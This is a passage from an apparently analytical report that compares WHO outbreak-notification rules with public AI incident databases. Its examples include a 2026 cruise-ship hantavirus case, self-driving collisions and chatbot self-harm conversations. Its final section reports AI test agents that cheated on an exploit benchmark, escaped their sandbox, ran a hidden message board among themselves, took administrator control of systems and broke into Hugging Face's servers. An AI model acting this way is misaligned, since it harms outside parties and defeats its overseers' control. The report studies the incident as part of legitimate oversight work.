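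Four diseases in Annex 2 skip the assessment questions. A country must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

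A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of the questions. Officials must always go through the questions for cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and some other diseases, and for any event of potential international concern whose cause is unknown. An unknown cause makes notification more likely, because it is one of the examples given of an unusual event. Having too few laboratories or epidemiologists to investigate also makes notification more likely, because it counts towards a yes on the first question.

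If fewer than two answers are yes, the country does not have to notify WHO yet, but it must reassess when it knows more. It should also consult WHO when it has too little information to answer the questions.

WHO can use reports from news media and other unofficial sources without waiting for a government to report. Countries must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours about risks they find outside their own territory, for example when a traveller arrives ill. Before acting on an unofficial report, WHO must ask the country concerned to verify it. The country then has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to provide the information it has.

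### A cruise ship in 2026

On 2 May 2026 the United Kingdom notified WHO of severe respiratory illness on a Dutch-flagged cruise ship in the Atlantic. The ship had left Argentina on 1 April and had since called at remote islands, including the British territories of Saint Helena and Ascension. WHO (2026), a bulletin published two days after the notification, gives enough facts to work through Annex 2, though the British assessment may have used different reasons.

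| Question | Facts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Two people had died and a third was critically ill, on a ship with about 150 people aboard | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | A broad set of tests for respiratory infections had found nothing in the critically ill patient | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | People of 23 nationalities were aboard, and one patient had flown to South Africa | Yes |
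| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Passengers would want to land and fly home, and countries might refuse them | Arguable |

The first two answers were enough to require notification, and neither depended on knowing the cause. That same day, a South African laboratory identified the cause as hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. By 4 May there were two confirmed and five suspected cases, three of them fatal. By 8 May, WHO had counted six confirmed and two probable cases, and laboratories had identified the virus in all six confirmed cases as the Andes strain, which can occasionally pass between people.

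The notification led investigators to further cases. WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship ...* (2026) describes how WHO alerted 12 countries whose citizens had left the ship at Saint Helena, and how the alert led directly to a patient in Zurich on 6 May. Argentina supplied the passenger and crew lists, so investigators knew who had been at risk. The earlier investigators in Philadelphia had to work this out from questionnaires.

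The example also shows a weakness in the deadlines. The 24 hours start when a country finishes its assessment, so a country can meet the deadline and still report three weeks after the first death. The first passenger died on 11 April, and nobody tested him for an infection. A close contact of his died on 26 April, and the notification came six days later. One death from fever on a long cruise might not have alarmed anyone. Two linked deaths were a stronger signal, but one occurred on the ship and the other in a Johannesburg emergency department.

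### The amendments of 2024

WHO's member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Four countries had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the waiting period, so their date was a year later unless they also rejected the new changes.

As amended, Annex 2 specifically mentions clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, a description that fits both SARS in its first weeks and the illness on the cruise ship. Countries now "should", rather than "may", consult WHO about events they cannot yet assess. The amendments also create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and commit WHO to helping countries obtain vaccines and medicines during an international emergency.

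Eleven of the 196 countries bound by the regulations rejected the amendments, according to the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. They remain bound by the previous version and can withdraw their rejections at any time. The United States was one of them, and its health department argued in HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that the changes would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions around the world. The amended text does not support this, since it defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice" and affirms each country's sovereign right to make its own health laws. WHO's director-general said that the decision was based on inaccuracies and that the United States had helped negotiate the amendments, according to Health Policy Watch's *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*. In Germany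 the obstacle was procedural, because approving the changes required a law. The lower house of parliament passed one in November 2025, subject to the upper house's consent, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*.

### How many cases get reported, and how fast

Even when the law requires reporting, the count is incomplete. Some people with a reportable disease never see a doctor, some doctors do not order a test, and some positive results never reach the health department. If 40% of patients see a doctor, half of those are tested, and half of the positive results are reported, the department learns of 10% of cases. The share differs by disease, and should be high for an illness that puts most patients in hospital and low for one that most people treat at home.

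Quinlisk said that a health department that waits for reports can follow trends even when it receives reports of only 10% of cases. If the true number of cases doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, reports double from 100 to 200. But reports would also double if cases stayed the same and doctors began to report 20% of them. Health departments can therefore rely on an incomplete count only while reporting habits stay roughly constant. When they need accurate numbers, they turn to active case finding, which costs more. For influenza, they can instead closely follow a small group of reporting doctors.

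Nobody can calculate the same percentage for international events, because nobody has counted the events that every government and newspaper missed. But WHO's records show who first told it about an event. In the Americas, national authorities were the first source for 51 of 73 events (70%) in PAHO (2021), a report from the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office. The figure in PAHO (2024) was 94 of 118 (80%). In Africa, by contrast, WHO's regional office found events through its own routine monitoring, according to WHO (2018).

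This monitoring involves a lot of sifting. WHO's European office said intelligence staff screened 224,000 pieces of official and media information in 2025 and identified 116 major events, about one for every 1,900 items. Many of the leads WHO pursues turn out to be real. According to PAHO's 2024 report, WHO asked governments in the Americas about 22 signals it had found through its own monitoring, and the governments verified 19 of them.

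Governments often miss the 24-hour limit for answering such requests. In 2017 WHO received a timely response to 38% of them in the Americas and 75% in Europe. In 2019 the figures were 43% and 88% (WHO, 2020). *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports, from WHO's figures, that countries worldwide answered 61% of 255 requests within 24 hours in 2025. WHO did not say what happened to the other 100 or so. Some late answers arrive soon after the deadline. Of 12 events that PAHO found in the media and asked about for its 2021 report, governments verified eight, half of them within a day and a half but one only after 28 days. The other four requests were still unanswered when PAHO wrote the report. It had first sent the most recent of these in January 2021.

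These figures suggest that the regulations have made reporting quicker than it was for SARS, at least for events that someone outside the government has already noticed. They are weaker evidence about events that a government could keep secret.

### The cost of reporting

A government that reports an outbreak can lose trade and tourism, while much of the benefit goes to other countries. South Africa notified WHO of the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions punished the country for being good at detecting new variants. Another government that saw this could reasonably conclude that it would be better off reporting late or putting less effort into detecting outbreaks.

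Annex 2 makes no allowance for this. Its fourth question treats a risk of restrictions as a reason to notify, so the duty is strongest where reporting is likely to cost the country most.

The regulations offer some protection through confidentiality. WHO may send other countries, in confidence, the information they need to protect themselves. It generally may not share a country's notification more widely with them until a condition is met, such as WHO confirming international spread or declaring an international emergency. It may inform the public only if information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. The country therefore has some time to investigate before the news spreads, a benefit that proposed safe harbours for AI developers would also offer. Confidentiality would have done little for South Africa, whose scientists announced Omicron publicly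 the next day.

WHO can also advise other countries not to impose restrictions, as it did within two days of the cruise ship notification. Governments that fear an outbreak can ignore this advice.

It is more dependable to have several people report the same event, so that no one of them can suppress it. The Bellevue-Stratford hotel lost most of its customers and closed after the Philadelphia outbreak, so its owners would have had little reason to report pneumonia among their guests. Staff who treated the patients called CDC, and they had no stake in the hotel. Laboratories have even less to lose from reporting a positive test. AI reporting laws, by contrast, put the duty mainly on the company that developed the model. Between countries, the other reporters are governments that find the disease in arriving travellers, and journalists or doctors whose accounts WHO can follow up. These reporters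 also give a government less reason to hide an outbreak, because if the news is likely to come out anyway, the government gains only a few days by staying silent and may lose its neighbours' trust.

### Investigation by consent

After receiving a report, WHO must offer to help the country assess the event, but it can send experts to the site only if the government asks for them or accepts the offer. If the government refuses, WHO should keep pressing it to accept and, when the risk is great enough, share what it knows with other countries. A government cannot veto the declaration of an international emergency. If it and the director-general still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general can consult a committee of experts and then decide. But if the government has kept WHO's experts out, WHO would be deciding without its own evidence from the site. WHO also conceded in its 2020 report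 that there are no effective means of enforcing the regulations anywhere in the world.

The investigation on the cruise ship went ahead because the governments involved cooperated. While the ship lay off Cabo Verde, a WHO officer, two Dutch doctors and an expert from the European Union's disease control agency went aboard, examined everyone and had those with symptoms isolated.

CDC has a similar supporting role within the United States, where state and local health departments are responsible for investigating outbreaks. Those departments have their own legal authority, so they can require an investigation even if CDC does not take part, whereas no international body can require one when a national government declines.

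## Public AI incident databases: self-driving cars and chatbot conversations about self-harm

Volunteers and software compile the broadest public records of AI incidents from published sources, mostly news stories, rather than from legally required reports like those used in disease surveillance. Journalists and officials use the totals to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

### Four collections of incidents

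Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* instead uses software to sort the world's news every day. The independent AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy) repository also takes submissions. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) draws 202 privacy and ethics incidents from this repository and calls it the largest and most up-to-date crowdsourced collection. An old description of the repository, reposted by beSpacific as *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gives its size as more than 1,000 entries.

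The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database. It uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sort them by type and severity of harm.

| | Source of entries | Scope | Near misses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions that editors review | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Yes, as incidents | Entry numbers reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 |
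| OECD monitor | News that software selects | Incidents (harm occurred) and hazards (harm is plausible) | Yes, as hazards | About 19,533 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026 |
| AIAAIC repository | Submissions and published sources | Incidents and "controversies" involving AI, algorithms or automation | No separate category, though a controversy need not involve harm | More than 1,000 (old figure) |
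| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | As in the AI Incident Database | As in the AI Incident Database | As in the AI Incident Database |

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how the database's editors decide whether an AI system is implicated in a harm. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Editors add a second article about the same event, or a later lawsuit over it, to the existing entry. They have more choice when events are linked but distinct. For example, they could enter the 20 visa applications that Anthropic disclosed as one incident, and also give a single application its own entry if it had a date, victim or consequence worth recording separately.

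A near miss qualifies only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. The database would include a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The guide also normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, such as when a developer's safeguards stop an agent during a sealed test, although other developers might learn a good deal from them. Entry 1828 also began in testing, but it affected an outsider. Agents that the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

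The OECD monitor operates on a much larger scale and relies much less on human judgement. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models use summaries to label about 1,000 AI-related events a day as incidents, hazards or unrelated. They then label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model merges entries that appear to describe the same thing. The monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in the spring of 2026. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 17,629 entries by mid-September and roughly 1,900 more by early December, an increase of about 24 a day.

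Hazards in this monitor are often warnings, forecasts or announcements rather than near misses. All six hazards among the 17 entries dated 1 December 2026 were of this kind. They included a central bank's concerns about cyberattacks and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. One entry labelled as an incident combined a breach of Canadian government networks with an unrelated British test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, where nobody could be harmed. Another entry appears to describe the same Canadian breach.

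Even people find it difficult to sort incidents by severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, measured by a version of the kappa statistic that gives partial credit for close ratings. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, and 0.31 is only "fair" on the usual scale.

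The reviewers then settled their differences, and MIT compared eight language models' answers with the agreed ones. Four of the eight models did worse than chance at identifying the risk category each system would have under the EU's AI Act. With clearer instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five of the tracker's classifications. However, MIT wrote these instructions after studying errors on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones. The two reviewers had also often disagreed, so matching their level of agreement is not a demanding standard.

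### Why counts are not risk

Counts from these databases reach the public as measures of danger. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, used the AI Incident Database to report that incidents had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. But the number of reports is a product of three quantities:

**reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that someone reports a harm**

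Suppose that in one year reports about a chatbot triple, its use quadruples, and the chance that a harm is reported doubles. Harm per use must then have fallen by more than 60%, to 3 ÷ (4 × 2) = 0.375 of its earlier level. With invented figures, the two years might look like this.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 4 million | × 4 |
| Harms per million conversations | 100 | 37.5 | × 0.375 |
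| Harms | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Reports | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

Total harm rose by half, although the last row alone would suggest that it tripled, and the average conversation became much safer. If use had quadrupled but reporting habits had stayed the same, the same 30 reports would mean that harm per conversation had fallen by only a quarter. If neither use nor reporting habits had changed, harm per conversation would have tripled. The database supplies only one of the equation's four numbers, the number of reports, so an analyst needs two more to calculate the fourth.

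The chance that an incident is reported is the hardest to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions that an incident must meet before it appears in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and keep a record. The record has to reach someone willing to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If each condition excluded half of the remaining incidents, only about 1.6% would meet all six. A shocking answer from an American chatbot has a good chance of meeting them if it spreads on social media. A credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English might never appear, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

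An incident's chance of being reported also depends on what editors look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May to July 2026, compared with 108 for November 2025 to January 2026 in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a small country whose local news rarely reaches the international press. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and then searched local coverage for older ones. Health investigators would call this active case finding. It made the record more complete, but the resulting cluster is not evidence that such videos are more common in Kosovo than elsewhere. The 148 entries also include a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021, so a rise in entries need not reflect recent events.

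The OECD monitor also shows incidents as a percentage of all AI news, to try to correct for media attention. That percentage has fallen, even though incidents seem to be getting more coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) similarly sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Shares show what journalists are writing about, but they can fall while harm rises. If harm and the coverage of it double while news about AI products and stock prices triples, the share of coverage about harm falls by about a third.

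### Self-driving cars: a test against mandatory filings

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI technologies for which researchers can check a public database against a more complete record. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its cars' total mileage every year. These filings provide a count of collisions and a measure of exposure, and neither depends on news coverage.

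*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, compared these filings with the AI Incident Database. The database contained 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 reports about them, mostly from news media. On average, the reports came out 170 days after the events. The curve the researchers fitted to these delays has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for much of the average. Anyone using the database to follow recent events would still have to allow for incidents that had happened but were not yet in it.

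The researchers wanted to know whether the database could show what stage a problem had reached. They proposed six phases, modelled on the way health agencies describe epidemics:

1. **No evidenced occurrence.** Nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has detected one.
2. **Rare occurrence.** Incidents are sporadic and few for the amount of use.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated.** Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist yet.
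4. **Endemic and unmitigated.** Incidents settle at a high, steady rate.
5. **Endemic and mitigated.** They continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
6. **Rare and mitigated.** They are infrequent and mild, and the controls work.

Each phase calls for a different response. A regulator might simply keep watch during the second phase but open investigations during the third.

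The researchers assigned each month a phase based on how the number of incidents compared with its average and whether it was rising. They applied this rule separately to the database and the California filings. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. Knowing a month's phase in the database would therefore have helped almost nothing in predicting its phase in the filings.

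The main reason is that the database recorded so few incidents, between none and four a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports. In 46 of the 85 months compared, the database had no incidents, so the rule put those months in the first phase. California had at least one collision in every month, so none of these 46 could match. In the other 39 months the two sources agreed 13 times, while about eight matches would be expected by chance. The monthly totals were only weakly correlated (0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not help much. A method for detecting lasting changes found five in the filings and three in the database, and two of these changes coincided.

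The comparison also has weaknesses. The database series seems to include Tesla cars under human supervision and vehicles outside California, neither of which the state's filings cover, so some disagreement was inevitable. The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. The mileage figures cover only December 2020 to November 2024, so the researchers assigned phases using the number of incidents rather than the rate per mile, although their definitions call for a rate. In the four years with mileage figures, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. This is consistent with incidents continuing because the cars drove more rather than because they drove worse, but the decline in the rate was small enough to be due to chance.

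### What expert readers added

Abraham and colleagues then asked whether people who knew the industry could learn more by reading the same entries. They set aside the Tesla incidents because a human was supervising the car, and noticed that most of the remaining activity was in California. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on miles driven. On this basis, they picked out three turning points: the first incident involving a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, in February 2016; the expansion of its competitor Cruise, marked by a crash in June 2022; and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

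The statistics did not explain these dates. A reader can learn from a single article that a new company has entered the market, which an algorithm that counts incidents cannot detect. The researchers say that they identified two of the most important changes in the California record by reading. These are presumably the ones in December 2021 and August 2023, in which case the readers' dates were six months and two months late.

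This is weak evidence that expert panels work. The readers were the researchers, they already had the California results, and nobody scored their answers against those of other readers. They also assumed that the cars were not becoming more dangerous, although a regulator would want to find out whether they were. The paper acknowledges that the readers identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. In a fairer test, several experts who had not seen the filings would each use the database entries to date the changes, and their answers would be compared with the filings and with one another.

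For most AI harms no mandatory filings exist, so researchers have to find a substitute for miles driven. When Abraham and colleagues applied their method to 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), they estimated exposure from the number of "stars" given to eight free tools on the software site GitHub. Stars indicate how popular a tool is among programmers, but not how many fakes people make with it. The researchers found a lasting rise from March 2022. Under the six-phase rule, the period since then counted as endemic and mitigated, but they changed the label to unmitigated because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. They may well be right, but the new label came from their knowledge of the subject and not from the data.

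### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

In several lawsuits, families allege that chatbots without adequate safeguards contributed to the suicide of a relative, often a teenager. These cases made the news because someone had died. Far more people talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts without anyone else knowing, and the chatbot's responses may matter a great deal to them. Mengesha and colleagues used only public information to try to estimate whether such responses were becoming more harmful.

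They began with a question in four parts, much as an outbreak investigator begins with a case definition:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and conversational AI systems.
- **Opportunity:** those in which the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the system encourages such thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** each calendar year, here 2024 and 2025.

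The second part of the question defines the exposure and the third defines the harm, so the analyst has to look for both numbers from the start. The analyst counts responses rather than injuries, so a response can meet the criteria even if the user came to no harm, and one person may have many such conversations.

The researchers first used a language model to search the AI Incident Database. The search found two entries that fully matched the question for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries were about individual deaths. Of the 2025 entries, six described individual people, three described safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers, and three were composite reports about a general pattern.

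Because one entry can describe many harms, the model also estimated the number in each. The total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The increase comes almost entirely from two of the composite reports. One covered a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other assessed chatbot characters on several platforms that appeared to promote self-harm and other dangers. If OpenAI had made its statement a year earlier, much of the apparent increase would have shown up in 2024 instead. OpenAI's figure is also a count of users who may be at risk, and most of them may have received an appropriate answer.

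The OECD monitor had a similar problem. A search found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing composite reports and duplicates left one case for 2024 and three for 2025, involving four people in all. Recorded cases increased in both databases, but the numbers are too small and too dependent on news coverage to measure the increase reliably.

#### Estimating exposure

For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used figures from companies and market researchers. They took the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, multiplied it by the 18% who live in the United States, and scaled the result up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that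 percentage to all chatbots gives about 51,000 such conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. The estimated yearly totals were about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

They then estimated how often the response was harmful, using OpenAI's published evaluations of how well successive models handled difficult conversations of this kind. They inferred that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying month by month gives the following totals.

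| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesirable response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

By this estimate, chatbots became considerably safer per conversation, but the number of undesirable responses rose by two-thirds because many more people were using them. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating". Their other categories are "escalating", when harm per use rises and use does not fall; "concentrating", when fewer people are exposed but each faces more harm; and "receding", when neither use nor harm per use is rising. "Mitigating" can sound too reassuring, because it means only that the rate of harm is falling, and total harm may still be large or growing.

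#### How uncertain the result is

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values within those limits and classified each draw. They classified 58.6% of draws as "mitigating" and 9.8% as "escalating". The remaining 31.6% were unclassifiable because a trend was too close to flat. They rate their confidence as medium.

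These percentages depend on margins of error that the researchers chose by rough judgement. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although both are estimated from the same number of users. If that number were twice as high in both years, harm and exposure would both double and harm per conversation would not change. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's evaluations.

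That makes the evaluations the weak point of the estimate. They used especially challenging conversations, so the share of poor responses in ordinary ones may have been much lower. Some models also do worse as a conversation goes on. OpenAI had published nothing comparable for models before GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. The researchers also had to assume that other companies' chatbots improved in the same way, while OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to 60%. Google's Gemini had the second-largest share, but as of May 2026 Google had not said how many of its users have conversations about self-harm. Character.AI and similar services are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, so an average across all chatbots could hide a worsening problem on those services.

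The incident databases had almost no effect on the final classification. Their totals set a minimum for the harm estimate, but even the inflated figure of 110,025 is far below 4 million. The decisive numbers came from OpenAI's internal records, and outsiders had them only because the company chose to publish them.

The same method fails for some other kinds of AI harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not tell which way the trend was going for cyberattacks and deepfake scams. Attackers do not disclose how often they use AI, and failed attacks usually go unreported, so nobody knows the number of attempts. Harm from agents that act without being asked is hard to measure for a different reason. No public source counts the tasks that these agents perform, although their developers could.

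### Use in an investigation

A database can alert people to a problem it cannot measure. One unusual event may be reason enough to investigate, as with the first anthrax patient in 2001. The two matching deaths from 2024 were too few to show a trend but enough to justify asking chatbot companies how their products respond to users in distress. The OECD does not independently check the facts in its entries, whereas WHO asks governments to verify outbreaks it finds in the news. Atherton and McGregor describe the AI Incident Database as a record of public allegations that editors do not judge one by one.

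The databases can also provide a lower bound on harm, since the true amount should be at least what people have documented. To calculate it, an analyst has to remove duplicates and count only events that involve identifiable people or organisations. The total will be small, but it does not depend on a language model's rough estimate for a composite report.

Neither use lets an investigator determine what caused the harm. An event enters the AI Incident Database only if an AI system is implicated in it, so the suspected cause is part of the definition of an incident. An analyst therefore cannot use the entries to compare people who used a chatbot with people who did not. Comparing two chatbots is no easier, because the one with more entries may have more users or attract more reporters.

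An investigator would also need to see what the AI system did. Entries contain the text of published reports. A court filing may quote part of a conversation, but the full transcript stays with the developer, the user or whoever ran the test. The entry on the Trajectory Labs evaluation does not identify the models. Trajectory had said only that they were publicly available frontier models, and Epoch AI, which wrote the report, left out their names because it had not independently verified which models were involved.

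## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: two investigations of one incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and were looking for ways to cheat.

For most AI incidents, outsiders have only news stories or a company's summary. In this case, three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. It came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. The outside report is 91 pages long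 and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents begin leaving notes for one another in an internal software store, which becomes an improvised message board. |
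| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and sees agents reaching the internet against the rules. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test and to the board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the software store. Responders find that agents have gained administrator control of it and take it offline. |
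| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt store. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. |
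| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to agents that have taken control of part of its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, contacts Hugging Face and stops the tests. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible. |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives further details at Black Hat, a security conference. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports. |

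OpenAI made the connection while trying to warn Hugging Face. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its records of the attack. By then its investigation was well under way. Its AI-based monitoring had detected the breach (SC Media UK, *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*), and the company had contacted the FBI (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

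OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach nine days after the first break-in, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and about eight weeks after the sighting in late May.

The monitoring partly worked, since the June alert reached people who correctly traced it to the agents, but nobody connected the separate sightings. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. A line list of unexpected agent behaviour would have shown them the May and June reports next to the July outage. That might not have changed the outcome, because the on-call staff in June knew about the board and still let the test run.

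OpenAI treated the July outage mainly as a security flaw. It blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests within two days, but the agents soon found another.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded a mistake in its blog post but not in its technical report. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that the blog post says early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could" have.

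### OpenAI's own investigation

OpenAI's report covers a longer period than METR's. It runs from the first notes in spring to the shutdown of the main model in late July, and includes the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems and the training that shaped their behaviour. OpenAI also asked outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings.

The company blames a combination of tasks that could not be solved, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents. Its best evidence concerns the tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. For every 100 tasks discussed, 93 came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 7 from the other 700, which gives a risk ratio of (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) = 47. An unsolved task was therefore 47 times as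 likely to be discussed as one of the other tasks.

A ratio of 47 is far too large to be due to chance, but it has more than one possible explanation. Agents with unsolvable tasks probably also ran longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board. To separate the two effects, an investigator would compare solvable and unsolvable tasks among agents with equal budgets. OpenAI's report does not include that comparison.

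OpenAI also reviewed the main model's training. Agents had sometimes received rewards after breaking out of the limits of a task or copying a hidden answer, and such behaviour became more common during a training run, as one would expect if the rewards had taught it. A similar run without such rewards would provide stronger evidence.

The company then tested possible remedies. In preliminary experiments, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also states that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The monitoring result is less impressive because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the breach, just as a case definition written from one group of patients will usually fit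 those patients well.

The report has little on the decisions people made. It does not explain why on-call staff let the June test continue. A team noticed the board in May, but the report does not say whom that team told. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing its response to such incidents. The report measures the breach by the servers and data the agents reached, so the number of agents involved has to come from METR.

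### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July, and the three researchers began work that evening. They could answer seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute?

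OpenAI had asked for the last question. The terms excluded several others, including whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records began on 7 July, which may be why Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The researchers saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to the rebuilt software store. The scope of their investigation did not include the sightings in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July.

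They had planned to stay for two days. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and received about 200. The full contents of the message board, some 1.2 million entries, arrived late on 31 July, their last day. In a draft the next day, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the researchers back for 5 and 6 August, and this time they checked how much they were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but they could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

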